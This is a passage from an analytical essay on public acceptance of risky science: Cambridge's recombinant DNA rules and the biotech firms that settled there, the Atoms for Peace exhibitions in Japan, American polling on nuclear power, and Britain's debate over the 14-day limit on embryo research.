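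Scientists disliked several of these rules. Meselson thought the EK2 requirement would have been strict enough for P4 experiments and doubted that any other site had it. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor who by then chaired the board, replied that NIH might later move P4 experiments down to P3, and that the precaution was a small burden on researchers. David Baltimore of MIT, who had signed the Berg letter, disagreed that the burden was small. He wrote to the MIT provost that he wanted to do research that was "legal by NIH" standards but forbidden in Cambridge, and added, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or travel to Cold Spring Harbor in New York, though this was partly because Harvard had not finished building its P3 laboratory. The new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, admitted that many biologists felt "severely handicapped",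 but thought that if suitably safe organisms did not exist, that was a reason to create them.

### The company that wanted the rules back

The committee had little to do once the universities had settled into their routines. By the spring of 1979 it had lost so many members that it could not legally act. A 1978 ordinance had also repealed the city's recombinant DNA rules by mistake. The error was discovered in 1980, when Biogen wrote to the committee about opening a laboratory. Sullivan then called the committee back together to deal with the company.

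Scientists from several countries founded Biogen in Geneva in 1978 and spread its laboratories across borders so that no single government could stop its work. One founder, the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, had gone to Britain's Porton Down biological warfare laboratories to clone genes because he feared delays in Cambridge. In 1980 an investor warned Biogen against Cambridge and suggested neighbouring cities instead. But the company's vice president for finance found no suitable site in Somerville and reported that officials in Malden were uneasy about the work. He wrote that Cambridge had the strictest rules but that the dispute there was over, whereas "there is uncertainty in surrounding communities".

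The dispute continued in East Cambridge. At a hearing in October 1980, a former member of the review board, speaking as "Mrs. Average Citizen", said that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened" of a factory beside their homes. The board reconvened to advise on Biogen and found that much of the local sewage ran through wooden pipes that were more than a century old and leaked into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it left the building, and it accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It would not accept yearly permit decisions, because the city could then withdraw its consent after the company had spent millions of dollars on the site.

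The council passed the revised ordinance in April 1981 by 8 votes to 1, with Vellucci against. It allowed large-scale commercial work with a permit and an annual inspection, and made firms share the cost of the enforcement staff. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* quotes Councillor Saundra Graham as asking, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?" Biogen's president said the ordinance held "no surprises".

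Another firm, the Genetics Institute, struggled to open in cities that had no such rules. One of its founders was Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biochemist who had clashed with Vellucci at the 1976 hearings. In late 1980 the company chose a disused silversmith's building in Somerville, just outside Cambridge. Somerville had no academic recombinant DNA work and so had never debated the subject. The company told the city that early fears had been the work of "left wing radicals" and publicity-hungry conservatives, and Ptashne offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. About 200 unpersuaded residents came to a meeting, where one alderman asked how people in Somerville should feel if scientists themselves had found this frightening five years earlier. The aldermen would not grant a permit, and the company gave up on the site. It went next to Boston, where residents of the Mission Hill neighbourhood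 were already fighting local hospitals over a diesel power plant. It opened there only after a dispute that ended in an ordinance much like Cambridge's. The site had no room for manufacturing, and in 1982 the company moved to Cambridge.

By then the mood in Cambridge had changed. When Biogen sought permission in the spring of 1982 to build a pilot manufacturing plant, no resident came to object. The chairman of the biohazards committee said, "I think that's the biggest news." Vellucci privately told the Genetics Institute's chief executive that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in the city.

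### Did regulation create the biotechnology cluster?

The Boston area now has the world's densest concentration of biotechnology firms, and Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that Cambridge's ordinance helped bring them there. They say the rules, the most restrictive in the country, created an "unexpected business friendly environment" that anchored the industry. City officials like this explanation. Sam Lipson, who has chaired the city's biosafety committee since 1998, reports in *The Cambridge Model* (2003) that Biogen's managers said the established review process was part of the city's appeal.

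Scheffler explains why banks and landlords began asking the Cambridge committee for proof that a firm had a permit. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to other uses. Firms without products had little to show a bank, and lenders worried that public opposition might delay or stop a building. Cambridge had already debated genetic engineering, so a permit from the city removed the worry about opposition.

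The strongest rival explanation is nearness to the universities. Biogen's American scientific advisers told their European colleagues that being close to Harvard or MIT was "of key importance", and the Genetics Institute's founders wanted to be within about 15 minutes of Harvard by public transport. Rules cannot explain why either firm looked at the area in the first place. An industry can also grow without strict rules. In the San Francisco Bay Area, companies moved to towns that left them alone, and in 1982 the *New York Times* attributed California's faster early growth to its lighter regulation. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* quotes Scheffler's admission that the idea of regulation as an anchor "does not have a lot of pull" in economic theory.

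But nearness to the universities does not explain why firms chose Cambridge over its neighbours, because Somerville and Boston were also close. The rules probably did matter to that choice. The best evidence is Biogen's internal correspondence, which its managers wrote for one another and not to flatter the city. However, it covers only one firm, and the Genetics Institute's detour adds only a second case.

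Cambridge came to welcome the firms because it needed the money. Manufacturing jobs had been disappearing for decades. In the 1960s the city had cleared dozens of acres of East Cambridge for a NASA headquarters that never came, and the land across the street from Biogen stood empty. In 1980 Massachusetts voters limited taxes on residential property, so every town needed commercial taxpayers. At the opening of Biogen's plant, Vellucci said that he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes". Yet Somerville faced the same tax limit in 1981 and still turned the Genetics Institute away. Both cities had a financial reason to accept the firms, but Cambridge already had a procedure for approving them. The universities drew the industry to the area, and the ordinance helped determine whether the first firms settled inside the city or just outside it.

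Other communities later adopted rules as much for business reasons as for safety. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had them, and the industry's trade association, the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, had offered towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's. In 2009 the council began grading towns from bronze to platinum on how ready they were for biotechnology. In *We should support biotechnology research in Lynn* (Nicholson, 2022), Lynn's mayor recommended a similar ordinance partly because it "communicates to the industry that we are ready to be hosts". The number of communities with rules is therefore poor evidence that the public in each one demanded protection.

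### Fifty years of the Cambridge committee

The arrangement easily passes the first test of durable legitimacy, which is lasting twenty years. The committee still meets, under the name Cambridge Biosafety Committee, and 130 companies held its permits in 2026. Every new applicant must present its plans to the members in person. There is a small gap in the record between 1978 and 1980, when the rules were no longer on the books and apparently nobody noticed until a company asked. The city later guarded against a different kind of lapse by providing that, if NIH ever abolishes its guidelines, the last version stays in force in Cambridge (City of Cambridge, *Recombinant DNA Ordinance*, 2022).

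There has been one small accident under the rules. On 4 June 1982, weeks after the hearing that no objectors attended, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company's president took water samples from the sewers and answered pointed questions from city officials, and the company's expansion was suddenly in doubt. Biogen said the bacteria were harmless, and its pilot plant opened the next year. The rules survived, but nobody had fallen ill, and a spill that hurt people would have been a much harder test. Some fear remained, and when an alarm went off by accident at Biogen, the city's firefighters refused to go in.

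Those who lost the argument mostly accepted the council's right to decide it. Vellucci lost in 1977 and again in 1981, and later attended the ribbon-cutting. Baltimore complained to his provost, but he and his colleagues worked under the rules or took their experiments elsewhere. The court challenge came from Arthur D. Little, a Cambridge consulting firm that tested toxic chemicals for the Defense Department and sued when the city banned the chemicals. Massachusetts' highest court upheld the ban and a town's authority to weigh the risks of research to its inhabitants. The council had meanwhile returned to its 1976 method. After questioning a vice president of the firm in October 1983, it created a citizens' advisory committee on science, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Forms Committee to Give Advice* (1983).

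It is harder to establish whether the people who bore the risk accepted it. East Cambridge residents were frightened in 1980 and silent in 1982, and the promised jobs may have done more to change their minds than the inspections. In *Local Public Health and Biosafety in the Life Sciences sector*, Lipson (2023) told other towns that Cambridge residents "feel protected by the process" and now argue with laboratories about noise, parking and housing, while fear still drives debates in towns without the same history. However, Lipson runs that process and cites no survey.

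Boston's ordinance was almost identical to Cambridge's, but Boston let the public committee that enforced it lapse, while Cambridge's committee kept meeting every month to question the people who wanted to work under the rules. When Boston University proposed a biodefence laboratory in Boston in the early 2000s, the university kept most of the details to itself, and both residents' groups and Boston's own health commission asked the Cambridge committee how to set up community oversight. Neighbourhood opposition delayed the project for several years. The comparison is rough and somewhat favours Cambridge, because the Boston plan included work at the highest level of containment, which Cambridge had banned in 1977.

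## Did the Atoms for Peace campaign make people trust nuclear power?

Many of the millions of people who saw the Atoms for Peace exhibitions seem to have left more hopeful about atomic energy, but there is much less evidence that they came to trust the people who would build and run the reactors. In the United States, which began the campaign in December 1953, support for new reactors had collapsed by 1986 and took more than twenty years to return. Atoms for Peace was the biggest effort by the governments introducing nuclear power to win people over. They relied mostly on exhibitions, films and friendly newspapers, whereas residents of Cambridge, twenty years later, questioned the scientists and then set conditions.

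### The offer to the United Nations

President Eisenhower gave his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed that countries with uranium and other nuclear materials give part of their stock to a new international agency, which would distribute it for use in farming, medicine and electricity generation. He called peaceful atomic power "no dream of the future" and said he wanted to hasten the day when "fear of the atom" would begin to disappear (Eisenhower, 1953, text published by the Nuclear Museum). At the time, no power station in the world supplied atomic electricity to the public.

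Eisenhower considered it an advantage that his scheme could begin without inspections of every country's nuclear plants. The agency's founding statute introduced inspection. A government that accepted nuclear materials or expertise from the agency had to promise not to use them for military purposes and let inspectors check, which meant giving up some secrecy.

UN members unanimously approved the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it began work the next year, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. Its two jobs have always been to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons. Inspections became more important after the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons accept checks on all their nuclear material.

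The inspectors' record is mixed. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, where they had been routinely visiting the declared sites. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 might have them within a decade or so. Military alliances probably deserve much of the credit for the low number. The inspection system has lasted nearly seventy years, and because inspectors check on governments, it has not required governments to trust one another much.

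The speech also served American aims in the Cold War. The United States wanted the world to associate nuclear technology with American medicine and electricity while it went on building bombs, and the Soviet Union was competing for the same reputation. In 1954 the Soviet Union connected the first nuclear power station to a grid, at Obninsk near Moscow. *Engaging the Atom* (Kaijser, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a propaganda coup.

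### Controlling poison with poison

Japan was the hardest country to win over to peaceful nuclear power. On 1 March 1954, less than three months after the Atoms for Peace speech, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll scattered radioactive ash over a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. One of the crew died that September. By August 1955, more than 30 million Japanese, about a third of the population, had signed petitions against the hydrogen bomb, according to *Drawing A Line Between Peaceful and Military Uses of Nuclear Power* (2012), a history of newspaper coverage.

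American officials worried that Japanese communists would benefit from the anger. *The Coming of a Second Sun* (Zwigenberg, 2012) quotes a March 1954 memo in which a security adviser, E. G. Erskine, proposed building a reactor in Japan as part of a "vigorous offensive on the non-war uses of atomic energy". The officials found a partner in Matsutaro Shoriki, a committed anti-communist who owned the Yomiuri newspaper and had founded Nippon Television. Shoriki's aide Hidetoshi Shibata wrote in his memoirs that he had quoted his American contact a proverb about using poison to control poison, and had said that the good side of nuclear power could "smash anti-nuclear sentiment". At least one historian doubts that the meeting was as dramatic as Shibata described.

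The Yomiuri and the US Information Agency, the American government's overseas publicity service, opened their exhibition in Tokyo in November 1955. Visitors took a guided tour past models and films, and could work the "magic hands", a mechanical arm for handling radioactive material. The newspaper ran almost daily articles about atomic trains, atomic planes and "another sun". The exhibition travelled to cities from Hokkaido to Kyushu, and more than 2.5 million people saw it.

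The campaign spread and strengthened an enthusiasm for atomic energy that Japanese editors and politicians already had. Japan's three largest papers had all written hopefully about its peaceful use since the 1940s, and the Asahi and the Mainichi, both bigger than the Yomiuri, had done so in editorials. The Mainichi argued in 1949 that the first victims of the bomb could demand its peaceful use more loudly than anyone. Parliament's lower house passed a budget for reactor research in early March 1954, before the tuna boat got home. Readers had also heard far more about the promise than the harm, because the American occupation authorities had censored reports of the bombings until 1949, and a magazine first published photographs of the destruction in 1952. Some Japanese writers have concluded that Shoriki and the Americans talked the country into nuclear power, but the newspaper history makes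 that hard to accept.

### Making room in the Hiroshima museum

Hiroshima had already argued about atomic energy after an American congressman, Sidney Yates, proposed in January 1955 to give the city a reactor. The mayor, Shinzo Hamai, said becoming the first nuclear power city would "comfort the souls of the dead". The local council against atomic and hydrogen bombs objected, mainly because it feared the reactor would have military uses or become a target in another war. The Eisenhower administration did not support the proposal, and it went no further.

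The exhibition opened in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Museum on 27 May 1956. To make room, the city had moved out more than 2,000 relics of the bombing. Officials said that no other place was big enough. But in *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing*, Yamashita cites a newspaper report from that March in which the head of the city's industry bureau said the Information Agency had asked for the move because the relics could alter the exhibition's aim.

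Survivors were furious. One complained that the energy that destroyed the city was now "a tool to remove our most sacred relics". Others asked why the city had money for this and none for survivors' welfare. At a public meeting, a professor from Hiroshima University responded by asking them whether the museum was a shrine.

About 110,000 people came to the exhibition, and most of the recorded reactions were warm. A group of young women disfigured by the bomb wrote that they had arrived anxious but had come to see that atomic power could also advance mankind. A shopkeeper who had lost his parents and children in the bombing gave a television set as a prize for the exhibition's millionth visitor. But Ichiro Moritaki, a leading peace campaigner, asked what would happen to the radioactive waste, what the operators would do if a reactor malfunctioned, and why the exhibition explained neither.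 People need such answers to judge whether an operator deserves their trust.

In August 1956 survivors formed a national organisation, Hidankyo, which endorsed peaceful nuclear energy. Moritaki himself said that month that atomic power must become a servant of human happiness, a statement he later regretted. Zwigenberg thinks many opponents sincerely changed their minds, since the city had quarrelled over the reactor only a year earlier. He also notes that Hidankyo was campaigning for compensation and needed to avoid offending the conservative politicians who backed nuclear power. An endorsement given for that reason shows acceptance but is weak evidence of trust.

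The city kept some of the atomic energy displays in the museum, over its director's protests, and removed the last of them by 1967.

### What the Tokyo survey could show

The best contemporary evidence of the campaign's effect is a telegram that the Tokyo mission of the United States Information Agency (1955) sent home on 16 December, four days after the Tokyo exhibition closed. Staff had questioned people at the site before and after their visit:

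| Visitors who... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| expected to benefit personally from atomic energy in their lifetime | about 76% | 87% |
| wanted Japan to go ahead with atomic research on a broad scale | 76% | 85% |
| thought the US had made the greatest strides in peaceful uses | 57% | 71% |
| believed the US sincerely wanted to share its atomic knowledge | 41% | 53% |

The survey has several weaknesses as evidence of what people in Japan thought, though the mission cited it, along with the attendance and press coverage, as "conclusive evidence" of an outstanding success.

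The survey covered only people who came to the exhibition. The mission estimated that 45% of the roughly 350,000 visitors were students, 33% were office workers and only 6% were industrial workers. The estimate has no separate category for farmers, who were then a large part of the Japanese workforce. People who found the idea offensive presumably stayed at home. Three-quarters of those questioned already wanted broad atomic research before they saw the exhibition, and the figures come with no national poll to show whether the rest of the country agreed.

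The second set of answers also came straight after a guided tour of at least an hour and a half. A student who has just worked the magic hands may well tell an interviewer that atomic energy will improve her life, but lasting trust depends on whether she still thinks so at New Year, or after the next hydrogen bomb test. The telegram was sent four days after the exhibition closed, too early to show this. Tom Tyler, by contrast, went back to his Chicago respondents after a year. At the exhibition, the interviewers also worked for the hosts, so visitors may have given polite answers. The mission reported neither how many people it had questioned nor whether the same people had answered both times. If they were different people, some of the change could simply reflect who stopped to talk.

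Three of the four questions the staff asked concern hopes for the technology or American prestige. Only the one about sincerity comes close to measuring trust, because it concerns benevolence, and 47% of visitors remained unconvinced on that question after a tour designed to convince them. The staff did not ask about the people who would run Japan's reactors or check their safety, and could not have, because Japan set up its Atomic Energy Commission only in January 1956.

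Even if the gain on sincerity was real and permanent, twelve points among 350,000 visitors is about 42,000 people, in a country where 30 million had signed a petition against an American weapon. Press coverage reached many more people than the exhibition, but the survey did not measure its effect. The survey does show that visitors' opinions changed at once, most of all on the question that mattered in the Cold War. The share who thought the Soviet Union was ahead in peaceful uses fell from 19% to 9%.

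In February 1957 the board that coordinated US programmes abroad reported that foreigners still accepted America's lead in peaceful atomic energy, but had become more sceptical about public statements and wanted to see specific projects. The United States also asked 102 people in eleven countries who led the field, and 75% named America. The board's report is more useful than this survey, which covered only about nine people per country and included several industrialists in the atomic business. The report suggests that publicity had raised expectations that only working projects could meet.

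In 1957 some 750,000 people visited an exhibition at Amsterdam's airport, mostly to see the blue glow of a small working reactor. A week after it opened, the Dutch government proposed a swift move to nuclear energy. Kaijser and colleagues think that such exhibitions probably created broad enthusiasm, which helped governments start ambitious nuclear programmes. In many places that enthusiasm did not last through the 1970s. In February 1975 about 30,000 people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany, and the utility never built it. Citizen opposition later led Austria, Italy, Denmark and Portugal to give up nuclear electricity.

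### American opinion up to Three Mile Island

Americans were hopeful about nuclear power early on, but their hope was conditional. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the Roper Center's archive, lists a 1957 poll in which 20% were almost sure that nuclear power would bring great benefits and another 56% thought it could help "if we learn to use it wisely". By 1964, 45% expected it to be a benefit to mankind and 28% expected it to be a curse.

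Support was still strong in the mid-1970s. *Understanding Public Perspectives on Nuclear Energy* (1978), a review of more than 100 surveys for the US Department of Energy, puts average support in national polls at about 60%, with 23% opposed. But many people who liked nuclear power did not want a plant nearby, and their number was growing. In a 1976 Gallup poll, 45% of Americans opposed having a plant in their area. In October 1978 the pollster Louis Harris found people against one in their own community by 56% to 35%, after years of finding the reverse. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, a leading figure in America's reactor programme, wrote in 1976 that public acceptance was "the question that we missed rather badly".

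On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died and the radiation leak was fairly small, but the accident frightened the country. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* compares more than forty polls from the following months. In Harris's polls, supporters of building more plants had outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident. The lead fell to one point just after it, recovered to 19 by August, and dipped again when a presidential commission published its report in the autumn. In January 1980 it was 12 points, about half its level before the accident.

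People had a lower opinion of those in charge. Majorities accused the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, of hiding the danger. The federal regulator did better, with 44% rating its performance positively and 41% negatively. *Nuclear reactions*, an academic review of the survey evidence, describes trust in the industry after the accident as at an all-time low. Yet in the week after the accident, 67% of people thought nuclear plants were very or somewhat safe, slightly more than the 64% of six months earlier, and only 23% wanted to close all the plants. People could apparently believe that the company had lied to them and still accept nuclear power.

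*Resources* suggests that supporters and opponents of nuclear power each saw the accident as confirming their views. Supporters noted that the emergency systems had worked, and opponents thought that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. The share of people neutral towards the anti-nuclear movement fell by nine points in a year. Poortinga and Pidgeon later found a similar pattern with genetically modified food.

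### Chernobyl and the long return

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. That June, 73% of Americans told Gallup they would oppose a plant in their area, and for the first time a majority, 62%, opposed building more plants anywhere in the country. Approval of new plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 34% in 1986, according to a March 2011 CBS News analysis by Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues in *Poll*.

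It is less clear how much of this Chernobyl caused. The sociologist Eugene Rosa wrote in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001) that the accident "crystallized opposition". But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support*, which covers his analysis of 26 years of polls, reports that opposition had already grown strongly in the early 1980s, along with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. Both accounts could be partly right if the accident hardened a majority that already existed. Chernobyl's effect is also hard to isolate because oil prices collapsed the same year, 1986, giving people less reason to think they needed reactors.

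Whatever the cause, opposition to new plants lasted. In March 1999, 60% of Americans still opposed them and 26% were in favour. People were more accepting of existing plants. Even among those who opposed building more in April 1986, 47% wanted the existing ones to keep running and 45% wanted them shut. By the early 1990s, a majority favoured using nuclear energy when pollsters asked about it without mentioning new construction.

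Support then rose to 62% in 2010 on Gallup's question about using nuclear energy, and fell to 44% in 2016. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* shows it back up to 61% in March 2025. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found a similar recovery on the harder question of building more plants.

The highest figure comes from a firm with long ties to the nuclear industry. *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) reports that 77% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in May 2026, matching the record high in Bisconti's polling. *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (National Academies, 2023) observes that the industry's own polls are the ones that consistently find support. Bisconti's question is almost the same as Gallup's, but she draws respondents from an online panel, whereas Gallup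 telephones random samples, and the two polls were taken fourteen months apart. The trend is safer to rely on than the 77%.

All the pollsters agree on the direction, but support looks much weaker for a plant close to home. When Gallup (2026) asked again in March 2026 about a plant in people's own area, 53% were opposed.

| Question | Results | Pollster or source |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of building more plants | 69% (1977), 34% (1986), 57% (2008), 43% (2011) | Dutton and colleagues |
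| Favour more plants | 43% (2020), 59% (2025) | Pew Research Center |
| Favour using nuclear energy for electricity | 57% (1994), 62% (2010), 44% (2016), 55% (2023), 61% (2025) | Gallup |
| Favour using nuclear energy for electricity | about half (1983), 77% (2026) | Bisconti |
| Against a plant in their area | 45% (1976), 60% (1979), 73% (1986), 63% (2001), 53% (2026) | Gallup |

The wording of the last question changed between 1986 and 2001, so the fall after Chernobyl may be somewhat larger or smaller than it looks.

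### Why support fell, and why it came back

Rosa blamed accidents, growing mistrust of institutions and the industry's "misrepresentations" about safety, cheap electricity and waste. The claim about price fits the polls badly. In 1960 a slight majority of supporters gave cheaper electricity as their reason. In the mid-1970s, 42% of the public still named an economic advantage of nuclear power, while only 16% named an economic drawback. Opposition to local plants was growing before most people thought anyone had misled them about cost. The claim about waste fits a little better, since about 65% considered waste a major problem, but supporters worried about it almost as much as opponents did. People's views on plant safety best predicted which side they took.

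High costs probably mattered more than public opinion to the companies that would have bought reactors. Rosa notes that nobody had ordered one in the United States since 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. The lack of orders is therefore poor evidence that the public had rejected nuclear power.

Secrecy is a plausible cause of distrust in nuclear power, which began as a secret weapons project. In America, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until the mid-1970s. But polls after the Three Mile Island accident suggest that hiding the danger hurt the plant operator's reputation more than it hurt support for nuclear power.

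The link with weapons did lasting damage that no exhibition could repair. The National Academies describe an experiment in which 1,226 Americans each designed an electricity supply for 2050 that would halve greenhouse gas emissions. Everyone saw the risks and performance of six energy sources, but half of the participants did not see the sources' names. Those who did not know which source was nuclear got about 26% of their electricity from it, while those who did know got about 19%, roughly a quarter less. However, the experiment cannot separate fear of bombs from fear of cancer or another Chernobyl, and Hiroshima's survivors endorsed nuclear power in 1956 despite their memory of the bomb.

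Accidents caused the sharpest falls in support, including the one after the 2011 meltdown at Fukushima in Japan. Energy prices seem to explain more of the slower changes. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Nuclear Energy Highest in a Decade* reports that support has generally been higher when oil is more expensive. A majority opposed nuclear energy on Gallup's measure only in 2016, when petrol was cheap and there had been no new accident for five years. Bisconti found in 2026 that 44% of people who considered energy a very serious problem were strongly in favour, against 20% of everyone else. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* gives a similar explanation for the 1980s, dating the public's loss of interest in new plants to about 1982.

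Prices cannot fully explain the rise in support for nuclear power either, because it continued while the share of Americans who worried a great deal about energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025. By 2025, leaders of both parties were backing nuclear power and technology companies were looking for electricity for their data centres. In a Pew survey that year, 40% of supporters said their main reason was clean or low-carbon energy.

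### Does support depend on trust?

Support for nuclear power reached its record high in what Bisconti calls an "era of distrust", which suggests that trust in government and industry was not the main reason for it. Hardly any of the reasons supporters gave Pew concern the people in charge. They mentioned clean energy, efficiency, jobs and reliability, and 13% mentioned safety. Americans appear to have come to support nuclear power because they wanted what it could supply, much as the passenger in the first section may fly because the ferry takes three days.

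An airline passenger may rely on aviation inspectors even though she probably wouldn't mention them, and there are signs that support for nuclear power depends on a similar, limited trust. When Bisconti asked people in 2026 who gave accurate information about nuclear energy, they ranked safety experts at a nearby plant and the federal regulator near the top, and elected officials near the bottom. In the same survey, 87% agreed with renewing the licences of plants that "continue to meet federal safety standards", wording that implies someone reliable is checking. Resources found after Three Mile Island that pollsters could move opposition to new plants by 40 percentage points just by changing how much assurance about safety the question contained. People who distrust politicians can still trust inspectors, and without that trust, high energy prices might not be enough to win support for nuclear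 power.

Bisconti's experiments also show that a quick change of opinion may mean little. In 2025 she showed respondents one graph of how reliably nuclear plants run, and the share strongly in favour rose from 29% to 44%. In 2026 she used eight well-liked statements instead, some of them about safety, and the share rose from 30% to 33%. She measured both effects in a single sitting, as the Tokyo staff did in 1955, so she could not tell whether they lasted. Most Americans are still somewhat for or somewhat against nuclear power, and only 14% feel very well informed about it.

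The second test of durable legitimacy is whether public support survives a serious accident. In the United States, support for existing nuclear plants held up better than support for new ones. Most people wanted the reactors to keep running after Three Mile Island, but for a generation after Chernobyl a majority did not want more of them. The current recovery in support has not yet been tested by an accident.

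The fourth test is whether the people who bear the risk accept it, and here the figures are hard to reconcile. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that a record 46% want more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53% would oppose a plant in their area. Women were far more opposed than men, by 67% to 38%. Bisconti objects that "your area" is too vague, and found that 70% would accept a small new reactor beside the nuclear plant nearest to them. For many Americans, however, the nearest plant is hours away. Her 2022 survey of people who live near a plant is better evidence, and 78% of them said a new reactor there would be acceptable. But they are used to the plant, which often pays local wages and taxes, and anyone who could not bear living near it has had decades to move away.

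## Why did Britain accept embryo research and reject genetically modified food?

In 1985 British MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned research on human embryos. Five years later Parliament allowed the research under licence, and it has continued since. Genetically modified (GM) food sold well in British supermarkets in 1996, but by 1999 they were taking it off their shelves. Both disputes took place within fifteen years, with the same newspapers and political parties, so British attitudes to science in general cannot explain why they ended differently. The best explanation is probably that a long public debate about embryo research led to a legal limit, whereas GM soya was in people's food before most of them had heard of it.

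### A line at day 14

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in Oldham in July 1978. Newspapers celebrated, but many people suspected that scientists were secretly experimenting on embryos (Franklin, 2019, *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*). In 1982 ministers asked the Oxford philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1984). At Asilomar, by contrast, a biologist had chosen the guests, and nearly all of them were biologists.

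Before a crucial meeting in November 1983, officials counted eight letters to the committee in favour of IVF, 123 against IVF or surrogacy, and 284 against experiments on embryos. The letter-writers were self-selected, so the count was weak evidence of national opinion, but it showed the committee what opposition to expect. Warnock privately had no objection to experiments at any stage, but she thought public feeling required controls and a limit on how old an embryo could be when used in research. She reached this view before there was a biological basis for the limit.

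Early on, the members agreed to ask how much protection the law should give an embryo, rather than when life begins, which they considered a matter of belief as much as science. Anne McLaren, the committee's senior scientist, explained what happens in the first two weeks. Most of the cells in an early embryo go on to form the placenta and membranes, and only a small disc of cells becomes the body. At around day 14 a line called the primitive streak appears on that disc. Until then the disc may still produce one baby, twins or none, so the members could argue that no individual yet existed. The spinal cord and nervous system have not begun to form either, so the embryo cannot suffer, as Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule* points out.

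Warnock did not want the law to depend on the streak alone. Another scientist might propose a more important stage, or a researcher might claim that a particular embryo was developing late. With a limit in days, anyone could "count the days on the calendar", as she put it in an interview that Franklin quotes. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* also quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14". An inspector or a newspaper reader could tell whether a laboratory had broken the rule without having to trust its account of the biology.

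Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, later called the justification for 14 days "a bit tortuous", because an embryo does not become special at any particular point. Calum MacKellar of the Scottish Council on Human Bioethics goes further in Biopolitical Times' *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*, complaining that the committee never tried to explain coherently why an embryo deserves respect. Both are right about the philosophy, but the 14-day limit, like a speed limit, can be arbitrary and still be clear enough for people to know when they have broken it.

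The committee reported in July 1984 and recommended allowing embryo research up to the fourteenth day, under licence from a new independent body. Seven of its sixteen members dissented on some part of the research proposals.

### A ban that ran out of time

Most speakers in both Houses of Parliament attacked embryo research in the autumn of 1984. In December the Ulster Unionist MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to ban creating or using a human embryo except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. The bill won its main Commons debate in February 1985 by a large majority. It failed that June only because its supporters could not get enough parliamentary time, and with a few more hours of debate Britain might have rejected embryo research.

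Scientists had begun lobbying before the February vote. In *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, Theodosiou and Johnson (2011) describe how Cambridge researchers contacted MPs and wrote to newspapers in the last weeks of 1984, then joined forces with a birth control campaign in January. They lost the vote but kept lobbying, with help from the Medical Research Council. In November 1985 the lobbyists founded a campaign group, Progress, which won the support of several disability charities. Johnson was one of the Cambridge researchers, so he is writing partly about his own side.

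Medical bodies also started to apply rules before the law required any. In March 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. Applicants had to explain why they could not use animals and how the work related to a medical problem such as infertility, according to *Species Choice and Model Use*. The Authority was a form of self-regulation, as at Asilomar, but its founders offered it as a stopgap until Parliament acted, whereas Asilomar's organisers had wanted to keep legislators out.

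The campaign's best argument was that embryo research could help fight disease. In an April 1985 poll, 32% of people supported the research. When the pollsters asked opponents whether they would favour it if it helped to eliminate genetic diseases, nearly half changed their minds, and support reached 51%. Opponents were asked to assume that the research would succeed, so the poll is better evidence that the argument was persuasive than of people's settled views.

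The same argument divided opponents of embryo research. Powell wanted doctors to be able to test IVF embryos for inherited disease before transferring them to the womb, a technique now called preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD). Some of his allies were appalled because doctors would discard affected embryos. Supporters of embryo research replied that nobody could develop the test without research. Powell then challenged the scientists to show him actual projects, and Theodosiou and Johnson think the challenge pushed them to do the work.

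In April 1990, five days before the decisive Commons vote, Robert Winston's team at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested in this way. MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. Winston believed the announcement had decisively changed parliamentary opinion, but he had an obvious interest in thinking so, and the announcement followed five years of lobbying.

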